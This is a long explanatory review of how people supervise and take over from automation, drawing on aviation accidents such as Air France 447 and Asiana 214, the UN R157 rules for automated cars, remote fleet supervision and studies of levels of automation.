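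This seems a good idea, but Rosenkrans reports no results from tests with pilots. Airlines also have reasons to want many modes, since the most efficient way to fly depends on the circumstances and different customers ask for different features. Pilots already simplify the system for themselves. Sarter and Woods found that they became proficient in only some modes and mostly used those. This works only as long as the automation doesn't switch to an unfamiliar mode by itself.

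Merging two modes under one name does not simplify the automation's behaviour if designers keep the rules of both. The pilot has fewer names to learn, but the automation can still surprise them in just as many ways.

### Should the automation change modes by itself?

A stricter remedy would be to forbid any mode change that the pilot has not commanded. The strongest evidence for this comes from a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans mentions. Researchers changed the vertical mode without any command from the pilots, and 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path, although the display had shown every change in the normal way.

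But a complete ban would remove some useful mode changes. An autopilot has to stop climbing when it reaches the selected altitude. On the 737-300, if a pilot selects too steep a climb, the automation changes to a mode that maintains a safe speed, because the aircraft could otherwise slow towards a stall. Asiana 214 might even have landed safely if its autothrottle's wake-up feature had worked in HOLD, because the autothrottle would have changed mode by itself and added thrust as the speed fell.

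A more practical rule is to allow automatic changes that pilots expect or that protect the aircraft, make them work the same way in every mode, and announce them clearly. By that standard, the inconsistent wake-up feature was a worse fault than the automatic changes themselves. A US safety group of airlines, manufacturers and regulators made a similar recommendation in 2003, saying that automation should tolerate errors or, at a minimum, alert the crew when the mode they want does not suit the aircraft's height and speed.

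### Making changes visible

Under FAA guidance, a new mode label should attract attention briefly, for example by flashing inside a box for ten seconds. This is a weak safeguard, because pilots in Boeing's research missed 30–40% of mode changes even though a green box appeared around the new label. Most of these misses were presumably harmless, but the Asiana crew also missed a label that the display had marked for ten seconds.

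Pilots also have to work out from a label what the mode will do. Mumaw (2024) argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that the display should also show the automation's target, whether the automation can reach it, whether it is approaching a limit and how the crew can intervene. On flight 214, such a display might have shown that the automation was about to climb to 3,000 feet and, moments later, that nothing was controlling the speed. The NTSB also recommended a low-speed alert for landing that accounts for the aircraft's height and how long its engines take to respond. Such an alert would help even a crew that was wrong about the mode.

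*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) applies similar ideas beyond the cockpit. It proposes 14 rules of thumb for designers, based on 120 articles and feedback from 21 practitioners. One rule is to make every signal easy to tell apart from the others, for instance by varying its shape and sound as well as its colour. Another is to show current data alongside past values and expected future ones. This would suit a falling airspeed, which can look correct for a moment, as it did at 500 feet on flight 214. The practitioners used the rules to evaluate existing technologies, which did not test whether designs that follow them cause fewer mode errors.

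*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality headset display for supervising up to 15 drones as they inspect buildings. Each drone can fly by itself, follow a route the operator edits, or be flown manually, though only one drone at a time can be in manual mode. When the operator takes over a drone, it turns yellow on both the three-dimensional model and the flat map, and two other displays show the word "Manual".

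Early versions automatically centred, rotated and zoomed the model to follow the selected drone, but pilots complained that they lost sight of the wider mission. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a gentler zoom. Their test with six professional pilots suggested that one person could supervise five to ten drones while still following the mission. With more drones, the pilots mostly reacted to problems as they came up. The test compared fleet sizes, not displays, so it does not show whether the consistent marking prevents mode errors.

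### Checking the logic before anyone flies it

Designers can also look for confusing behaviour before they build the system. Degani and colleagues' description of a system as a list of active modes makes this easier, because software can work through the possible lists. Take just four parts of the 777's automation:

- autothrottle: controlling speed, controlling thrust, or in HOLD (3 modes)
- autopilot: on or off (2)
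- left flight director: on or off (2)
- right flight director: on or off (2)

That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The designers also write down what moves the system from one combination to another, such as pressing a button or reaching an altitude. They then state a rule that should always hold, such as that thrust must increase if the autothrottle is switched on and the speed falls below a safe minimum. In model checking, software searches the possible sequences of events for one that breaks the rule. Here it could find the Asiana sequence, in which the pilot selects flight level change and pulls the levers to idle, and the speed then falls with the autothrottle in HOLD.

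A team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins applied model checking and mathematical proof to a simplified model of a regional jet's automation. They reported in 2003 that even a partial analysis had revealed hidden modes, pilot inputs that had no effect, unintended side effects and missing feedback about the current mode.

Formal analysis is probably the most thorough way to find rare combinations, since test pilots can fly only a small fraction of them. However, it checks only rules that somebody has thought to state, and it cannot predict whether a tired pilot will notice a label. Manufacturers also have to act on the results. The FAA's test pilot found the 787's inconsistency without any formal analysis, but Boeing decided not to change it.

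### More levels or hidden changes?

The evidence suggests that supervisors lose track of the mode more because changes are hidden than because there are many levels. The crew of flight 214 did not know that one function, speed control, had gone from automatic to manual. The 1995 experiment and the choices of Sarter and Woods's experienced pilots support the same conclusion.

The number of modes still matters. The Strasbourg crew probably confused two similar-looking modes, without any hidden change. More modes also mean more rules to learn and more possible transitions. None of these studies compared many modes with few while keeping the automatic changes the same, so the relative importance of the number of modes and the automatic changes is a matter of judgement.

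An adjustable-level design with three or four clearly different settings, changed only by the operator, could therefore be less confusing than an ordinary autopilot. Adaptive switching is riskier because the machine changes the settings.

On/off control prevents mode confusion only if the automation cannot switch on or off unnoticed and "on" always means the same thing. In the 1972 Miami crash, a light push on the control wheel disengaged the function holding the aircraft's altitude. The crew, preoccupied with a landing-gear problem, did not hear the altitude warning. On the 737 MAX, MCAS switched on while the pilots believed they were flying by hand. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 switched on the autopilot while trying to land, but it was still in the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the crew pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled and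 crashed.

In manual fallback, the person does not command the handover. A loud alarm makes a complete disconnection hard to miss, but a partial one can be much less obvious. In 2007 a Boeing 737 flew through another aircraft's wake during a turn, and its automation stopped steering towards the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed until they were about 70 degrees off course and air traffic control corrected them.

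## Can a person take over in time?

The pilots of that 737 flew some distance in the wrong direction, but they were at a safe height and the controller corrected them before any harm was done. With less time, the same lapse could have been fatal. The time budget for a handover is the time left before harm, and it must be long enough for the person to notice the problem, understand it and act.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when it detects a barrier across its lane 300 metres ahead and asks the driver to take over. The car will reach the barrier in ten seconds, but the driver has less time than that. Firm braking, at 5 metres per second squared, stops the car in 90 metres. The driver therefore has to be on the brake within the first 210 metres, which the car covers in seven seconds. An attentive driver might need:

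- 1 second to notice the alert and look up
- 3 seconds to understand what is ahead
- 1 second to brake

That makes five seconds, with two to spare. A driver who had been reading might need six seconds to understand the scene, or eight in all. He would be only one second late, but he would start braking 60 metres from the barrier and hit it at about 62 km/h.

Of the three steps, understanding the situation usually takes the least predictable amount of time. A loud alarm gets attention quickly and a practised movement takes a second or so, but working out an unfamiliar situation can take minutes. The time available can also shrink after the handover begins, because a person who reacts wrongly may make the harm happen sooner. Both problems occurred on Air France flight 447.

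### Flight 447, second by second

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the accident using flight recorders recovered from the Atlantic seabed almost two years later.

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 02:02, as the Airbus A330 was entering a belt of tropical storms at 35,000 feet. Two copilots remained. The one flying had 2,936 flight hours and was implicitly the relief captain, but his colleague, who had more than twice as many hours, soon took the lead in practice.

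At 02:10 ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which is used to calculate airspeed. When the computers detected inconsistent speeds, the autopilot and the autothrust (Airbus's autothrottle) disconnected, and the flight controls changed to an alternate law, or control mode, that lacked automatic stall protection.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds since disconnection | Event |
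|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0 | Autopilot disconnects; the pilot flying takes the controls, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up |
| 02:10:10 | 5 | Stall warning sounds briefly, and again three seconds later |
| 02:10:16 | 11 | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:36 | 31 | The left speed display is valid again and shows 223 knots, about 50 knots slower than before |
| 02:10:51 | 46 | Stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
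| 02:11:42 | 97 | Captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 02:14:28 | 263 | Aircraft hits the sea |

The crew noticed the disconnection almost at once and named the main symptom 11 seconds after it, 35 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The remedy was fairly simple. Without a reliable speed, pilots can keep the aircraft flying safely by setting a known pitch angle and engine thrust. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed started with such settings, which pilots were supposed to know by heart. In principle, the crew had time to respond, but neither copilot called for the procedure.

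The crew's own actions also partly explain the 46 seconds. The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed. When the BEA simulated the same period without his inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and height changed little. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. If the crew had kept the wings level and done very little else, they would probably have had one good speed reading again while the aircraft was still close to its cruising height.

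At its highest point, about 38,000 feet, the aircraft was stalling with its nose 16 degrees up. The stall warning then became misleading, because the computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed drops below 60 knots, and the warning stops. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and brought the warning back. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

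The captain came back just as the warning stopped after 54 seconds. He had missed the whole sequence, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. Nobody in the cockpit ever said the aircraft was stalling. The BEA thought by about 02:12 only a very determined crew that understood the situation well might still have recovered.

The pilot had his hands on the controls within about a second, but he never gained effective control. His takeover time would have been excellent if measured only until he took hold of the stick.

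### What other crews did with the same failure

Other airliners had lost their speed readings in this way before flight 447. The BEA examined 13 other cases at cruising height, on A330s and A340s from five airlines. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, and the stall warning sounded in nine. In one case the false readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, whereas no display on flight 447 was wrong for more than about a minute.

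All 13 crews kept their aircraft within safe limits. Their height varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after a stall warning, the largest of 3,500 feet. Yet the recordings and the crews' accounts show no sign that any crew carried out the unreliable airspeed procedure, and four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. The crews seem to have stayed safe by roughly holding their cruising attitude, or descending a little, until the readings returned.

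People took over successfully without a correct diagnosis, which is one encouraging sign for manual fallback. But the manufacturer, the airline and the authorities had treated the existence of a procedure as protection against the failure, and crews did not use the procedure.

The sample is obviously biased, because the investigators could study only flights for which they had both recordings and a crew report, and they left out several other known cases. One of those, which they describe separately, was much more like flight 447. In 2003 the probes of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM iced up, and both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them by pulling the stick all the way back. When the stall warnings sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. Over four minutes the forces on the aircraft swung between nearly twice normal gravity and slightly less than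 zero. The aircraft's height changed by less than 600 feet, and the pilots recovered.

### Surprise, poor information or lack of training?

Surprise is the most natural explanation for the first few seconds. The BEA considered surprise normal for any crew and attributed the size of the first nose-up input largely to the startle effect, an abrupt, partly reflexive reaction to a sudden event. The pilot flying had also been uneasy about the storms for some time.

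*Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes a similar reaction two years later on an A340 from Caracas to Paris. A gust set off an overspeed warning, and the pilot who was not flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled his stick as far as three-quarters of the way back for six seconds. He later said he did not remember doing it. Telling pilots to be gentle with the controls will not be enough if a trained pilot can make an input like that without knowing it.

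But startle does not explain why the pilot on flight 447 kept pulling back on the stick. The investigators offered several possible reasons without choosing between them. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or he may have been half-consciously following his earlier plan to climb above the cloud.

Poor information probably matters more here. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the crew got no message about it. The screen for fault messages listed consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, in a quickly changing order. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and may have helped drown out that warning. The other pilot could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the sidestick.

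The flight directors also changed mode without announcement, which may have made a fatal input look correct. These steering bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and came back by themselves several times. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they reappeared in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. During the stall, they could have led the pilot to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up.

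Training explains why the procedure did not come to mind. Both copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but at low altitude and without the stream of fault messages. They had practised approaching a stall at around 10,000 feet, when they were expecting the warning. The margin before a stall is much smaller at cruising height, where neither had trained in flying by hand. Their training met the regulations. According to the BEA's report, as quoted by Jackman, such exercises were repetitive and well known to crews, and did not test "the capacity to react to the unexpected".

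None of the three explanations is sufficient alone, because the 13 other crews faced much the same surprise in the same kind of cockpit, presumably with similar training, and came through safely. The difference on flight 447 was a large nose-up input that nobody fully corrected. Still, the explanations lead to different remedies. Designers can hardly prevent surprise at a failure that most pilots never meet, but they can display the cause of a disconnection and keep a stall warning on for as long as the stall lasts. Both measures can shorten the time pilots need to understand the problem, and the crew of flight 447 ran out of time at that stage.

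The BEA also criticised the reasoning behind the handover. Designers assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. Both protections depend on the same startled pilots, so they are not independent. A crew that fails to steady the aircraft has little attention left to diagnose the fault. The authorities had classed the loss of airspeed as "major", the category Boeing later chose for a false activation of MCAS. Both ratings depended on assumptions about how pilots would react.

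### The conviction of Airbus and Air France

The dispute over who was responsible reached a French criminal court in 2022, and in 2023 the court acquitted Air France and Airbus. It found that both companies had made mistakes, but that no one had proved those mistakes caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the decision and convicted both of involuntary manslaughter, as Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reports. It fined each company the maximum of €225,000.

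The court held Airbus at fault for underestimating the sensor problems and failing to inform airlines' crews properly, and Air France for not training its pilots for the failure or informing them adequately. The companies already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the type of probe involved. The first aircraft received its new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

Prosecutors had to prove both negligence and a causal link to the deaths, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). The two courts disagreed about the causal link. The appeal judges held that the companies had started the chain of causes that included the pilots' actions. They called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and did not rule out pilot errors, but said that nothing could be held against the crew.

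That goes further than the accident report, which lists the pilots' inputs among the events that led to the crash but was not meant to assign blame. Both companies said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) noted that the ruling contradicted the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case and the prosecutors' position at the first trial. It is taking the case to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which will consider questions of law rather than what happened in the cockpit.

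If this verdict stands, a manufacturer or airline in France will find it harder to rely on a person to take over and then blame that person for being unprepared. A verdict cannot establish how many seconds a crew needs.

### Ten seconds' notice

Flight 447's pilots got no notice before the autopilot disconnected, and regulators of automated cars have tried to guarantee drivers some. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving systems that steer a car within its lane and control its speed for long periods. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs'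 *UN R157*.

The text is still changing. *UN R157* (2026), a July proposal from the carmakers' and parts suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, mainly concerns how national approval authorities consult one another.

Under the regulation a handover goes as follows:

1. The car reaches a planned event, such as its motorway exit, or meets an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. It then issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over.
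2. Any built-in screen the driver was using for something else switches off.
3. The car keeps driving while it waits.
4. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop. It may not start this until at least ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve by itself. Under the regulation, a collision is imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not avoid it.

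The higher speed limit makes the ten seconds much harder to provide. At 60 km/h a car covers 167 metres in that time, and at 130 km/h it covers 361. Stopping from 130 km/h at 5 metres per second squared takes another 130 metres. The car would have to recognise an obstacle about 490 metres away to give a driver ten full seconds and still leave room to stop. It can anticipate a motorway exit that far ahead because the exit is on the map, but it can't anticipate a load falling off the lorry in front.

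The regulation therefore does not depend on the driver for the most urgent events. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it stops relying on the driver, though not every driver will necessarily be ready by then. Flight 447 differed mainly in that its automation had no safe action of its own to fall back on. The minimum risk manoeuvre still carries risks. The car may have to stop in its own lane, where other vehicles can run into it, and the failure that caused the handover may also have damaged its ability to stop well. The 2023 version reduces the first risk by allowing the car to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

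### The slowest drivers

Measured takeover times vary widely, from five to 17 seconds in the studies that helped turn Google against shared driving. With ten seconds' notice, a driver who needs 17 could still be getting ready when the car starts its minimum risk manoeuvre.

Such people can be hard to see in an average. Imagine 20 drivers, of whom 19 take over in six seconds and one, who has fallen asleep, takes 25. The average is just under seven seconds, well within a limit of ten, but one handover in 20 fails. At that rate, a fleet that made a million handovers a year would have 50,000 failures. A designer needs to know how long the slowest driver in a hundred or a thousand takes, and a simulator study with a few dozen volunteers cannot measure that. The volunteers also know that someone is watching them, and usually that something is going to happen.

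Typical figures have caused the same problem in aviation, where the crews who switched MCAS off took far longer than the four seconds Boeing had assumed.

### Sharing the wheel instead of handing it over

Another approach avoids a complete handover by keeping the driver's hands on the wheel. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, using a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Their 24 participants repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling only the steering. In every automated run, the car failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without sounding an alarm, so the driver had to notice and intervene.

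With shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, and each could sense the other's force. With traded control, a light push on the wheel gave the driver complete authority. The automation began to take authority back once the driver had pushed more lightly than that for over a second. Each participant drove four runs with each system and then rated, among other things, how much they felt in control, responsible and understood by the car.

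The more the driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Participants disliked a car that resisted their steering, but welcomed gentle guidance that matched what they already meant to do. This suggests a trade-off between shared and traded control. Shared control needs no handover, but in an emergency the driver may have to overpower automation that is still steering toward the motorcyclist. Under traded control, the automation yields immediately but then regains control without a clear decision by the driver, which can lead to the mode confusion described earlier.

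The experiment does not establish which system is safer. George and colleagues mainly wanted to test a way of measuring drivers' sense of control, and they deliberately used simple versions of both systems, without the takeover requests that a real car might give. Their participants were all between 23 and 36, came from the university, and had been told beforehand that the automation might fail, so they would have been readier to take over than a driver an hour into a dull journey.

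### A ship that keeps itself safe while it waits

The person who has to take over a vessel may be supervising it from land, as with the uncrewed vessels in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, in which takeovers were likely to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. On conventional merchant ships, surveys suggest that officers can need minutes to reach the controls and understand the situation.

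Rather than try to make the operator faster, the team gave the vessel something safe to do in the meantime. Their design follows a draft code from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The draft required a vessel that leaves its normal operating conditions to enter a predefined fallback state, notify the operator and let a person override it at any time. The sequence has three stages:

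1. A small, fast program compares what the camera sees with the vessel's past experience and raises an alert if the scene is unusual.
2. A slower AI model that can interpret images chooses one cautious short manoeuvre from a numbered set that other software has already checked keeps to open water. If in doubt, it holds the vessel's position.
3. The operator takes over with a joystick, which always has priority.

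The image model is included because some hazards have to be interpreted as well as detected. Ordinary collision-avoidance software can steer around a floating object, but it does not recognize a flag that signals divers in the water or a burning boat that needs a wide berth.

The team tested the system on 40 harbour scenes. Its choices matched those of human judges better than those based on simple geometric rules did, and it kept further away from fires. Models that responded in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. The whole sequence, from the alert to joystick control, also worked in a trial in a real harbour.

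This is a promising way to address the time budget, since it lengthens the time before harm rather than requiring a person to react faster. However, the time the model takes to answer counts against the same budget, so an answer that takes eight seconds will come too late for a hazard five seconds away. The harbour trial involved only one vessel and one camera view. The method also suits slow vessels that can hold their position, which an aircraft cannot do, although it may have other safe actions available.

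### When many machines need help at once

Remote supervision saves labour only if one person can look after several machines. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator could reliably supervise several ships in realistic conditions. In a controlled study they cite, operators did worse with three vessels than with one, and whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond materially affected the takeover.

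With a fleet, a request may have to wait its turn before the operator can notice, understand and act, which adds a fourth item to the time budget. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of the city and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests arrived at once that some answers came late.

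Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to deal with a car's request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day, ten requests arrive each minute and no car waits. In a power cut, 60 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes, even though the workers are as quick as before.

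Planning for the average number of requests for help also fails here, because a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update affects many vehicles in the same way at the same time. Stopping is also less safe for a fleet than for a single car, because dozens of cars stopped at a city's junctions when the traffic lights are out can block buses and fire engines.

Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, and they would have almost nothing to do the rest of the time. Letting one answer apply to many cars would probably help more, since a worker who knows that a whole district has lost power does not need to confirm each junction separately. An operator could also take cars off the road as soon as the queue begins to grow, while workers are still free to guide them to the kerb.

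## Do intermediate levels keep people ready to take over?

A remote worker who answers a request from a driverless car has usually not been following its journey, so they have to work out the situation from scratch. With adjustable levels, a supervisor who keeps part of the task throughout should understand it well enough to take over the rest. Experiments only partly support this, and the benefit depends largely on which part of the task the person keeps.

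### Two early experiments

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. When the program failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had stopped working out decisions themselves and were passively following the program's. Intermediate levels of automation worked best for both awareness and the return to manual work.

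The next experiment complicated this result. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, compared ten levels of automation from a scale they devised. The scale divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigns each to the person, the computer or both. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Thirty students watched boxes of different sizes and colours move towards the centre of a screen. They gained points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

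These are five of the ten levels. The person and the computer shared the monitoring at every level between the first and the last.

| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
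| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

While the automation worked, students processed the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they planned and the computer helped with execution. In two of the ten-minute trials, students had to take over the whole task three times, for a minute each time. They were slowest to recover after working at level 3 or level 8. At both levels, boxes were lined up in advance for the computer to process, and Kaber and Endsley suggest that students were thinking about future boxes when they suddenly had to handle the present ones themselves.

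So a level near the manual end of the scale left people about as badly prepared as one near the automatic end. Students recovered better when they had been eliminating boxes one at a time, which suggests that carrying out the current action matters more than having a large share of the task.

The results for situation awareness were also unexpected. Students understood the state of the task best at the levels where the computer made or helped make the selection, probably because they had more time to look at the screen. But these levels included level 8, so good understanding did not guarantee a quick recovery.

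The experiment used a simple game, and the students must have expected more failures after the first one or two. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives some support from a more realistic task. Pilots steered and monitored by hand while a computer did some or all of the targeting. They responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept the decision to release the weapon than when the computer handled targeting entirely. This does not show how well they would have coped if the computer had failed.

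### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to help while it worked but do more harm when it failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares it to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder.

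The experiments measured such different things, from tracking errors to diagnosis times, that averaging the raw results would have made no sense. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and checked whether the ranking for performance ran the same way. Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares the conditions in pairs. Suppose an experiment has four degrees of automation, which makes six pairs. If performance is better at the higher degree in five pairs and worse in one, then:

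tau = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

A value of +1 means that every increase in automation improved the result, and −1 means that every increase made it worse. The averages were as follows:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Individual results as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 unchanged, 1 worse |
| Performance after return to manual | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 4 with no decline |
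| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 unchanged, 2 better |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 unchanged, 2 higher |

These figures measure how consistently results went in one direction, not how large the differences were, so they don't show whether a recovery took one second longer or one minute. If there were no ties, an average of +0.51 would mean the higher degree did better in about three out of four pairs, and an average of −0.34 would mean it did worse in about two out of three.

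The benefit in routine work is well supported. The costs are less certain, because fewer experiments measured them and the results were more mixed. Onnasch and colleagues also tested only for effects in the direction they expected, which gave p-values of 0.03 for performance after failure and 0.049 for situation awareness. Testing for effects in either direction would roughly double both values, putting them above the usual 0.05 threshold. The scoring may also have hidden some real effects, because it counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, and small experiments often miss real differences.

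### Is there a threshold?

The most useful finding for designers comes from six experiments comparing systems that analyse information with systems that select actions. In these experiments, the average correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and reached −0.90 for performance after failure, close to the worst possible value of −1.

Onnasch and colleagues explain this by the "generation effect", which is that people remember things better if they have produced them themselves. An operator who has chosen each action has a fresh memory of what the system is doing and why, unlike one who has only approved or watched the choices.

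The explanation is plausible and fits the result of Endsley and Kiris. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, since the study-by-study figures show performance after a return to manual for just two of the six. Both were run by overlapping teams that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The search for a threshold also began after the main results were known. The finding is a good reason to be careful about automating decisions, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

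An experiment that Wickens describes in his 2021 talk supports the same boundary. Volunteers moved a simulated robot arm towards a target. In some cases an orange line on the screen showed them the best path, and in others an autopilot followed the line. After several hours of practice and six successful trials, they did a seventh in which the coordinates were wrong, so the line led into a table. The warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed.

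People using the autopilot performed best until it failed, but they handled the failure worst. People who had only the line also did better in the normal trials than those with no help, and their performance dropped very little when the automation failed. They were still moving the arm themselves, so they had more reason to look where it was going.

Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits come without risk, and each step up seems to add some risk. They advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a poor return to manual control would be a serious problem, but they do not conclude that intermediate levels are best.

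### When does more automation stop paying?

A designer who accepts the trade-off still has to decide which side matters more. That depends on how often the automation fails and how badly people cope when it does.

Suppose a factory can choose between a medium and a high level of automation. The medium system analyses the process and leaves the operator to choose each action. The high system also selects and carries out the actions, which saves £1,000 in every shift without a failure. A failure costs £50,000 with the medium system, because the operator catches it early, and £249,000 with the high one, a difference of £199,000.

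If *p* is the probability of a failure in any shift, the high system pays as long as:

(1 − *p*) × £1,000 > *p* × £199,000

The two sides are equal when *p* = 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 199,000) = 0.005, or one shift in 200. If failures are rarer than that, the high system is cheaper on average. It saves an average of £800 a shift if failures occur in one shift in 1,000, but loses £3,000 a shift if they occur in one in 50.

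If the extra damage were £100 million instead, the break-even point would be about one failure in 100,000 shifts. Few operators could show that a new system was that reliable, because doing so would take many thousands of shifts without a failure. An average cost may also be the wrong basis for a decision that puts lives at risk.

The routine saving can be smaller than designers expect. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that perceived workload in a complex control task fell with each increase in automation, even during disruptions, and that performance was most consistent at the highest level. But a middle level gave much of the benefit. If the last step up in automation saves only £100 a shift and the extra failure cost stays the same, the break-even failure rate falls to about one in 2,000 shifts.

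The simple calculation also treats the probability and the cost of a failure as independent, which they probably are not, because people watch a system less closely if it hardly ever fails. Suppose engineers halve the failure rate of the high system from one shift in 200 to one in 400, but operators become so used to success that the extra cost of each failure rises from £199,000 to £450,000. The high system, which broke even before the improvement, would then lose about £130 a shift.

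### Does the trade-off apply to professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and that one of those four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. They found little support for the trade-off in those four. This judgment may be slightly too harsh, because Onnasch and colleagues cite one of the four, Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots, as an example of worse performance when automation fails. However, the table in Onnasch and colleagues' paper includes a score for that experiment only on routine performance.

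Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, add evidence from four studies in nuclear plant simulators. In one, the automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators had to help when something failed. The researchers expected to find many people out of the loop. They narrowed the recordings down to 17 probable cases and had specialists examine them, but concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

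Another study undermines the idea of a "degree" of automation. The researchers tried to calculate how automated six realistic scenarios were, using records of what each controller, safety limit and automatic program had done. They could count the automatic actions or add up their durations, and could subtract manual work or ignore it. Almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible, depending on the formula. A model that predicts the effects of a higher degree of automation is of little use to designers who cannot tell which of two systems has the higher degree.

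The other two studies tested software that guides operators through procedures and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary table lists the participants as licensed operators, but elsewhere the same slides describe them as mostly engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the software. This makes the study a weaker test of professional crews.

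The second became the centre of the dispute when Jamieson and Skraaning published it as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews dealt with a valve that failed to close, either with manual procedures or at one of three degrees of automation. The degree of automation did not significantly affect how well they handled the fault. Their situation awareness scores rose with more automation, though the increase was only just significant.

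### Was it a proper test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment did not test the trade-off, because the valve failed but the software that helped the crews deal with it kept working. More help with a fault might well improve the response to it. A proper test would have required the software itself to stop or give bad advice.

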